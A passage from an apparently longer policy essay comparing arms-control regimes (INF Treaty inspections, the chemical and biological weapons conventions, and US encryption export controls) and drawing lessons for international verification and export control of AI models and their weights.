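The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. Both sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within eighteen months and the other missiles it covered within three years. By the end of May 1991 they had eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, a total of 2,692, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Crews first removed the nuclear devices, then burned or blew up the ballistic missiles and cut up and crushed the cruise missiles. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the nuclear devices, partly because the Americans thought it would be very hard to verify that warheads had been destroyed.

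During those three years the ban relied on rules about where missiles could be. Under Article VIII, each intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support site or in transit between them, and no journey could last more than 25 days. The owner had to report each journey within 48 hours of its end. A missile anywhere else breached the treaty even before the deadline for destroying it.

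Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases and updated it every six months. Inspectors checked the first list on the ground and watched the destruction of the missiles and launchers. For thirteen years, each side could also make short-notice visits to declared and formerly declared sites. The limit for each side was 20 visits a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185.

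The ban applied to American and Soviet missiles anywhere in the world, but it did not bind China, Britain or France, and it exempted missiles on ships and aircraft. Rowny also pointed out that the Soviet Union could fire its intercontinental missiles at nearer targets, so the treaty did not remove the nuclear threat to Europe or Asia.

### Thirteen years at the factory gates

In October 1987, shortly before the treaty was ready, Soviet officials disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked very similar to the first stage of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. A factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25. An inspector could not easily tell the two stages apart, so a photograph might not be enough to verify compliance.

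The solution was to monitor the factory's exits. The United States had suggested this earlier and then decided that a total ban made it unnecessary, but the Soviet negotiators revived the idea. The Americans could station up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock, use an imaging machine to look inside every missile canister that left, and open eight canisters a year. They chose these canisters at random, which a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists describes as a deterrent because the Soviet Union could not know which ones the Americans would open.

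Soviet inspectors had matching rights at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They worked in shifts, patrolled a two-mile fence and watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through the plant each week. The two governments argued over the American imaging machine at Votkinsk until they agreed to change how it worked. Otherwise, according to the Federation of American Scientists history, the system came to work roughly as the negotiators had intended.

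Although the ban had no end date, the treaty's inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001 and monitoring at both gates ended that day, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

### The dispute over the 9M729

American intelligence believes Russia started secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Coats set out the case in late 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might look lawful to an observer who did not know that both involved the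 same missile.

The short test flights could not show that the 9M729 complied with the treaty, which defines a cruise missile's range as the distance it can cover in its standard design before its fuel runs out, however far it flies in a given test. If one missile falls within the banned range, every missile of that type is banned. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) cites the State Department's conclusion that the 9M729 fell within the banned range under this definition, so all missiles of the type were unlawful.

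Russia denied any breach and accused the United States of violating the treaty, an accusation Coats called false. He said Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its name, and then claimed it could not fly far enough to be covered by the treaty. Coats was speaking for one party to the dispute, and his statement gives no flight data. The treaty set up a commission where the parties could discuss such disputes, but it gave nobody the power to decide them.

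In February 2019 the American ambassador to Moscow defended his government's decision to leave the INF Treaty, which he called "one of history's most successful security agreements" (Huntsman, 2019). The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, after the required six months' notice. Russia said it would refrain from deploying missiles that the treaty had banned. The blog post *The Moratorium That Was None* records that Russia announced the end of this moratorium on 4 August 2025.

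This history shows that seeing a missile does not always prove a violation. It did for the SS-20, which the treaty listed by name and both sides could recognise. By 2018 both governments agreed that the 9M729 existed but disagreed about how far it could fly, which nobody can tell from a photograph. The dispute does not favour regional rules, because a European limit would have needed the same definition of range and added a disputed boundary. It does show that a ban on a class of weapons needs an agreed way to decide whether a new weapon belongs to the class, and that this question may arise long after inspections have ended.

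### Missiles and files

The case against a regional limit is even stronger for AI models. An SS-20 moved to Siberia was out of Europe until someone brought it back, but a developer who sends a model's weights abroad still has a copy at home.

The argument for a total ban applies less well to AI models. Any copy of a banned model that inspectors found would still be a violation, but they could not subtract deleted files from a declared total, as they did with crushed missiles.

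Hidden missiles also deteriorate. American negotiators expected the ban on testing to make any secret Soviet missiles less reliable over time. They at first opposed letting the Soviet Union destroy missiles by launching them, because the flight data might help it maintain a secret force. A stored AI model needs no test flights and works as well after ten years as on the day it was hidden, provided its owner still has suitable chips.

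A model can therefore be eliminated in the INF sense only while its developer can account for every copy. That may be possible before release, or while the developer keeps the weights on a few secured machines. Even then, a guard at the gate would be little help, because weights can leave through a cable, while a missile has to leave its factory on a large vehicle. Inspectors could more easily keep track of the chips in a data centre, as some proposed treaties would have them do, because a chip can be in only one place at a time.

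## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The INF Treaty could ban the SS-20 missile without taking anything useful from civilians, but many poisons and germs have civilian uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies have also used to kill soldiers, and a laboratory that grows anthrax may be testing a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 use almost the same definition to ban both kinds of weapon everywhere while allowing peaceful work, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

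### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Both conventions use what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. They ban every agent of a class except those held for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A list of forbidden substances would be simpler, but it would deprive industry of useful chemicals, and a weapons programme could get round it by making a compound the drafters had never heard of.

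The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

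The permitted purposes fall into four groups. The first is industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work. The second is protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks. The third is military use that does not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning poisonous rocket fuel for thrust. The fourth is law enforcement, including riot control.

Nobody can inspect intent, so judging whether an agent is held for a permitted purpose depends heavily on its type and quantity. A laboratory with a few milligrams of nerve agent may well be using it to calibrate a detector, but that purpose could not explain a government's warehouse full of it.

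Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly prohibits members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work, such as vaccination, prevents disease. Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, come under both conventions.

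The criterion also keeps the bans from going out of date. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not yet on the chemical convention's lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon because the attackers had no permitted purpose for it. Members later added Novichoks to the strictest list, and the OPCW says the change took effect on 7 June 2020.

### One chemical in a field and in a trench

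Strawberry growers inject chloropicrin into the soil to kill fungi and worms. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch military intelligence reported that Russian forces were using it in Ukraine, according to IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), a digest from an Indian defence institute. By the Dutch account, drones dropped gas grenades on Ukrainian positions, and soldiers who fled their dugouts became easy targets for artillery or other drones. Chloropicrin can also kill at high concentrations in an enclosed space.

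The same liquid can be lawful in a grower's drum and a chemical weapon in a soldier's grenade. The grower has an agricultural purpose and an amount that suits the size of the field, whereas the soldier wants the chemical for its effect on human lungs and eyes. The convention also bans munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, even when empty. The status of ordinary tear gas, which the Dutch said Russia had used earlier, also depends on its use. Police may fire it at rioters, but the convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

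The criterion establishes what the law prohibits here, but not whether Russia did it. The Netherlands supports Ukraine, and Russia denies using chemical weapons. The United States had reached the same conclusion as the Dutch in 2024. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records that the OPCW judged the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" at the time.

### The three schedules

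The chemical convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and which sites inspectors visit. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. A chemical's place in them depends mainly on how dangerous it is and how much civilian industry needs it. The table combines these two factors with the inspection rules in the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms.

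| Category | What it contains | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons and close relatives with little or no other use, such as sarin | Every declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon agents and precursors with limited commercial use | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
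| Schedule 3 | Past weapons and precursors that industry may use in large quantities, such as chloropicrin | Production above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other production facilities | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | Production above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Members have to declare much smaller amounts than those that lead to inspections. For Schedule 2, the declaration thresholds are 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, each a tenth of the inspection threshold, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*. A declaration gives the plant's address, the amounts the plant produced, processed or consumed, its expected activity for the next year, and the purpose of the chemical. If the plant sold the chemical, the declaration also gives the type of buyer.

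Each government collects this information under its own law. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Britain's authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, and anyone making or keeping certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence.

The OPCW chooses sites to inspect using an algorithm based on the risk each plant presents and the date of its last inspection. Usually two to four inspectors come. After a briefing of up to three hours, they tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and follow the pipes from the raw materials to the reaction vessels and on to storage. They check whether the declared amounts are right, whether any chemical has gone missing and whether the plant has secretly made any Schedule 1 chemicals. On some visits they also take samples. In Britain's experience, inspectors visit a Schedule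 1 site every two or three years and a Schedule 2 site every three or four.

This system would probably not catch the diversion of chloropicrin. Under Schedule 3, only production makes a site subject to routine inspection, so the OPCW may inspect a factory that makes more than 200 tonnes a year but not the growers who buy from it. An army could also buy a tonne without triggering a routine inspection, enough to fill 2,000 grenades with half a kilogram each. Routine inspections are better at detecting a large secret programme, which needs industrial equipment and tends to leave traces of agents that no civilian factory should have.

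The convention also gives countries outside it a reason to join. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, so companies in a non-member country cannot buy these chemicals from members.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. To deal with hidden sites, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

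The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part X* sets out a timetable for inspecting an accused state. The state learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It may dispute the site's boundary, and the inspectors may have to wait up to four and a half days after landing before they can enter. While they wait, they photograph and log departing vehicles, and they can take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They may not search people who leave or their private cars.

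Inside, the inspectors follow rules called managed access, which protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, log off computers or let the inspectors enter only a certain share of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. It may also limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This limit could conceal a new agent that is not on any schedule. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that there is no violation. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

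According to the UK government, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and others have held practice exercises. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis of 33 arms-control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states do not use such inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual readings from computer monitoring automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another.

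Syria's case shows that a powerful ally can protect a state even after inspectors find a violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW later found that it had continued to use chemical weapons. Members suspended its voting and other rights in April 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues described the matter as largely unresolved in 2024.

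### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no counterpart to the OPCW. In 2024 the convention had 187 members and a support unit of three full-time staff, while the OPCW has about a hundred inspectors. Since 1987 members have agreed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine factories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. No one is responsible for checking on site whether these reports are true.

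The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. In 1973, the year after it signed, it set up Biopreparat to develop and make biological weapons under civilian cover. Wasil and colleagues put the organisation's staff at more than 50,000. Biopreparat produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles.

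Other governments had one strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect the site. It allows a member to complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western intelligence agencies learned the scale of the programme only when two of its senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

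These revelations strengthened a long-standing demand for inspections. In 1991 members set up a group of experts, VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. A later body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated the protocol that followed, though Wasil and colleagues credit it to VEREX. The draft would have required declarations and visits, somewhat like those of the chemical convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed.

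The United States objected that the protocol's inspections were both too weak and too intrusive. Ambassador Donald Mahley said that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also objected that inspectors might learn its companies' commercial secrets. Both objections can be sincere. If inspectors need to see a great deal to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, a modest inspection may expose secrets and still miss the weapons.

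### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed a general theory of this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They observe that nearly all military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. They suggest that two other properties explain the difference.

One property is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. The other is integration, meaning how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and the civilian economy. When many firms and military units depend on a technology, every inspection risks revealing secrets unrelated to the agreement. Agreement is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and integration is deep, because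 states then need intrusive inspections and have the most to lose from them.

By these measures, chemistry is deeply integrated but fairly easy to distinguish. Chemical plants are widespread and have many trade secrets, but the worst agents have few civilian uses, armies need them in bulk, and a laboratory can identify them in a sample. Members of the chemical convention declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons when they joined, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Managed access lets inspectors look for such weapons without examining a company's recipes.

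Peaceful work is much harder to distinguish from weapons work in biology. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and workers can clean it between batches. The agents also occur in nature, so traces of anthrax near a laboratory do not prove much. A weapons programme can keep a small vial and grow more when needed, so there may be no stockpile for inspectors to find. The United States is more open than most countries, but public information does not establish the purpose of all its research on toxins. The Arms Control Association's *Lost in the Gap* reviews this research, including work on airborne ricin and botulinum toxin, and finds enough public information to suggest a medical or protective purpose for much of it, but not all.

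Integration was lower in 1972, when the modern biotechnology industry barely existed, so inspections would have exposed fewer commercial secrets then than in 2001. Vaynman and Volpe's theory therefore explains the American position in 2001 rather well, but it does less to explain why the drafters left out inspections in 1972.

### How much was politics

The history of the original treaty suggests that politics mattered a great deal. Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when his officials thought such weapons had little military use, so the United States had less reason to insist on verification. Britain, which first proposed the treaty, said in 1968 that verification was not technically possible. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory in almost any field at the time.

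A chemical weapons convention signed in 1972 would probably have had no inspectors, like the biological convention signed that year, although the chemistry would have been much the same. By the time governments finished the chemical convention in 1992, the Soviet Union had let American inspectors live outside its missile factory at Votkinsk, and had since dissolved. Governments had also won over much of the industry they planned to inspect. The UK government mentions intensive consultations with British chemical companies before the convention took effect.

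The failure in 2001 also had political causes. George W. Bush had taken office that January, and within a year his administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A different president might have kept negotiating, but he would still have faced the technical objection, and many American drug companies shared the worry about secrets.

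Inspectors would have been of some use in biology. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the programme was making weapons, despite their hosts' denials. They knew what to look for, partly because Pasechnik had already defected, and a routine team without such information might have seen only a large pharmaceutical company. A biological inspectorate would detect less than the OPCW does because of the technology, but that only partly explains why none exists, and politics probably accounts for much of the rest.

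In 2022 members set up another working group, which has verification among its subjects.

### When bans on weapons succeed

The CNAS study by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre compares many attempts at arms control from ancient times to the present. It weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness. A weapon may be horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens political stability. In the study, the feasibility of arms control depends on clear limits, compliance, verification and the number of states needed.

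Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, put considerable weight on clear limits. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both tried to bomb only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint soon collapsed. A complete ban on nerve gas is harder to break by accident than a rule about targets. The better record of complete bans is relevant to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

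Lamberth and Scharre also find that restraint in war depends heavily on fear of retaliation. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

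The two conventions satisfy most of these criteria. Both ban a whole class of weapon in all circumstances, and most armed forces have better ways of killing enemy soldiers. But they need nearly every country to take part. The biological convention plainly fails on verification, yet few states appear to have built biological weapons since the Soviet programme ended. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions also work without formal inspections. But a vial in a freezer is harder to see than those weapons are on a battlefield, and a state could be secretly running another Biopreparat while the biological ban seems to be holding.

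Governments can also disagree about a weapon's military value. The United States considered biological weapons nearly useless in 1969, but the Soviet Union soon afterwards put tens of thousands of people to work on them. One member of a ban can therefore believe it is giving up little while another still thinks cheating is worthwhile.

### Sarin and computer chips

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give several reasons why AI would be harder to inspect than chemicals. They write that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. The chemical convention's procedures from 1997 remain largely suitable, whereas AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year,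 while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

However, the comparison with sarin leaves out most of what the OPCW does. The drafters wrote the general purpose criterion because most toxic chemicals, like chloropicrin and unlike sarin, have legitimate uses. Chips are also more like a factory than a poison, and the OPCW already inspects plants that make no scheduled chemicals because their equipment could produce toxic ones. An AI treaty could similarly let companies run large clusters for permitted purposes, with inspectors checking their work against their declarations.

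This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could write such a ban, but a weaker answer to the problem of inspecting for compliance. A laboratory can tell the OPCW whether a sample contains sarin. No test of an AI model has the same standing, although developers have begun to define levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI resembles biology more than chemistry, because harmful and harmless work can run on the same chips and much of the economy now uses those chips.

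The criterion's reference to quantities would also be of little use for AI models. If a strawberry grower had 500 tonnes of chloropicrin, the amount itself would be suspicious. Quantity is weaker evidence in biology, because a vial can be grown into a stockpile. For model weights it is no evidence, because a hospital and an attacker each need only one copy, and the two files may be identical. An inspector could still count the chips, but would have to judge the purpose from what people did with the model.

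## United States export controls on encryption software

From 1954 until the end of 1996, the United States government classed most encryption as a munition, on the same list as guns and missiles. By the 1990s this included software that ran on a home computer and that anyone could copy in seconds. This was the longest attempt by any government to control the export of copyable files as if they were weapons.

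### How software became a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War almost all buyers were armies and diplomats, so officials put it on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of arms that nobody could export without a licence. The entry defined software by what it could do, and the State Department quoted it in a letter to the engineer Phil Karn as covering items "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". Officials mainly worried that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use good encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence.

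As with other export controls, the restriction applied only when the software left the United States. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption within the country.

It was hard to say when software had left the country. The federal appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999) describes how the government defined an export by the end of 1996. Putting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against downloads from abroad. For software in general, even showing it to a foreigner inside the United States could count. *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* explains that officials treated this as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country.

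### Forty bits for foreigners

An attacker with no better method can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In the mid-1990s the US government readily let companies export 40-bit products but rarely anything much stronger, so many companies made a weaker version for foreign customers. The domestic version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys. The export version also used 128-bit keys but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret.

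In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of a Netscape session and challenged others to decrypt it. The French computer scientist Damien Doligez announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* that he had found the key, and a second group found it independently at almost the same time. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists this and later attempts, including several on the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, which the American government had adopted for its own unclassified data.

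| Challenge | Secret key | Time to find it | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | 40 bits | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | 31.8 hours | Computers belonging to about 200 people |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | 3.5 hours | About 250 idle machines, most at Berkeley |
| January 1997 | 56 bits | About 90 days | Up to 14,000 in a day |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
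| January 1999 | 56 bits | 22 hours | The same machine and a network of volunteers |

These times depended partly on luck. In a mailing-list reply to the announcement of the 3.5-hour result, Bill Stewart calculated that the Berkeley student Ian Goldberg had tested only about a third of the possible keys. Even a full search, though, would have taken him less than half a day. An attacker didn't need a university's resources, either. In December 1995 a Massachusetts company said it had broken Netscape's 40-bit encryption with a single $83,000 computer, according to a magazine report relayed by Weld Pond (1995) in *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?*

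Limiting exported encryption to 40-bit keys makes sense only if intelligence agencies can search every possible key and criminals cannot. Once students could search them all overnight, the limit mainly exposed foreign customers' credit-card numbers.

### PGP on the internet and in print

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer from Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). A Senate bill had alarmed him because it included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should let the government read encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he testified that he gave PGP away because he wanted the American public to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

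On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, which political activists used worldwide. The other posted it to Usenet, an international system of discussion groups, with the label "US only". Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, says he believed the label controlled where Usenet sent the post, when it was little more than advice. In September 1992 he and volunteers from around the world released a second version in about ten languages.

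Soon afterwards the US Customs Service began to investigate him for breaking the arms-export rules. The investigation ended without charges in January 1996, after three years. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, admits that he wanted PGP to spread all over the world but kept quiet about it at the time because saying so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. By then no prosecution could have brought the copies back, and he thinks the case only made the program more popular.

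He also had PGP's source code printed as a book. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which a program called a compiler turns into instructions for the computer. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from the arms rules. It got no answer and published the book in March for $55, in a typeface that a scanner could read.

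Hortmann (1995) described in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how he rebuilt PGP at the University of Bremen by scanning the book. Its foreword warned that export might be illegal, but he found that international booksellers ignored this. Two years later, activists did the same on a much larger scale. They took the source code of a new version to Norway in 12 volumes totalling 6,000 pages, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers corrected the scanned text, as *Text Formatting in Literary Works* records, and produced a working copy that was legal outside the United States.

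Karn tested the same distinction with a floppy disk. The State Department had allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of many encryption methods. When Karn asked about a disk containing that code, the department ruled that it was a defence article because, unlike the book, it stored each program in its own file, which made the code easy to compile. This argument had some merit because few people would type in hundreds of pages of code, but once one group had done so, everyone else could copy the result.

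### Bernstein and the licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he did, even for the academic paper explaining the mathematics. After he sued in 1995, they dropped the requirement for the paper.

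On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority replied that cryptographers write source code for one another to read, much as mathematicians write equations, and that a text does not lose its constitutional protection just because it can also control a computer.

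That made the licence requirement a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely accept such rules. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review a refusal. The judges left open the possibility of a narrower licensing scheme with firm time limits and a right to go to court.

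The dissenting judge thought that people normally exchange encryption code to encrypt things. Judge Bright, who voted with the majority, saw merit in this view and suggested that the case might suit the Supreme Court, according to Internet Library. The ruling also has less authority than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The court had agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

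Neither case settles whether a government may require a licence to publish an AI model's weights. The Ninth Circuit expressly gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces. Weights are probably closer to object code than to source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, so a developer could argue that publishing them is part of scientific exchange.

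### From the Munitions List to the 2000 rules

On 30 December 1996 the Clinton administration moved encryption that was not specifically military to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stated that the move did not decontrol any of these items. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) ordered officials to control the software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information in it. He also exempted encryption from the usual provisions on foreign availability, under which the Commerce Department considers whether foreigners can buy a similar product elsewhere. He argued that exports could do harm even if similar products were available abroad, and that discussing the evidence might reveal secrets.

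The new rules in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996) let a company export stronger, 56-bit encryption products for two years if it committed to developing or selling "key recovery" products. These would let officials with legal authority read a customer's messages without the customer's knowledge. The company had to renew its permission every six months by showing progress on its plan. The bureau continued to exempt printed source code while controlling the same code on a disk, and reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

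The administration retreated from the key recovery condition in 1998, when it relaxed the controls on 56-bit products generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to foreign individuals, businesses and other non-government customers, though most products still needed a technical review before the first sale. According to USIA (2000), exporters could send source code abroad without a licence, but commercial sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained prohibited.

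Parts of the controls survived past 2000, the year Zimmermann remembers them collapsing. In 2002 the renamed export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), was still easing the rules for mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, allowing their export after a 30-day review. American software companies also helped the campaigners by lobbying Congress hard, because they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger products.

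### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 2013, governments again tried to control software exports, this time of tools for breaking into computers. Reporters and researchers had found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of some forty states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then controls under its own law. That December, the group added the term "intrusion software" to its control lists.

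To count as intrusion software, a program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carried out instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself. If they had, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would have been exporting it.

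Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. Explaining the exploit to a software company in another country could amount to exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed to apply the controls in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some to discuss bugs with its foreign staff. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications.

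The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal after receiving more than 200 mostly critical comments, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, with a broad licence exception for most customers outside hostile countries.

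The revised Wassenaar Arrangement control on intrusion software resembles the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A description of a software flaw can help either an attacker or a repair team, so the control depends on why the sender is sharing it. The control may have hindered some European spyware companies, but the best-known seller, NSO Group, is based in Israel, which is not a member of the arrangement. Israel applies the arrangement's control lists under its own law, and it licensed NSO's exports.

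### What the failure of the encryption controls proves

The United States could not contain encryption code that someone had already published or stop foreigners from writing their own. Officials could not see an export as it happened, and by the time they had a suspect, PGP was on several continents. Opponents of controls on AI models often cite PGP as proof that governments cannot control software, but the history supports only these narrower conclusions.

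Companies were much easier to control. Netscape, which had a known address and revenue to lose, shipped weak encryption to foreign customers for years. Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes the head of C2Net, a software company that moved its development offshore to avoid the rules, as saying that most others chose to sell "broken products" abroad. Some of this code long outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many web servers and browsers use the old export-grade keys, then read traffic that users thought was secure.

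It is hard to judge whether those years of weaker products were worth it to the government. Any intelligence it gained is secret, and many of the best-known accounts come from Zimmermann and other campaigners who wanted the controls to fail. The harm to ordinary users is easier to see, because encryption mostly protects people. A model that can break into computers can do more direct harm than encryption can, which gives a government a stronger reason to delay its spread, even by a few years.

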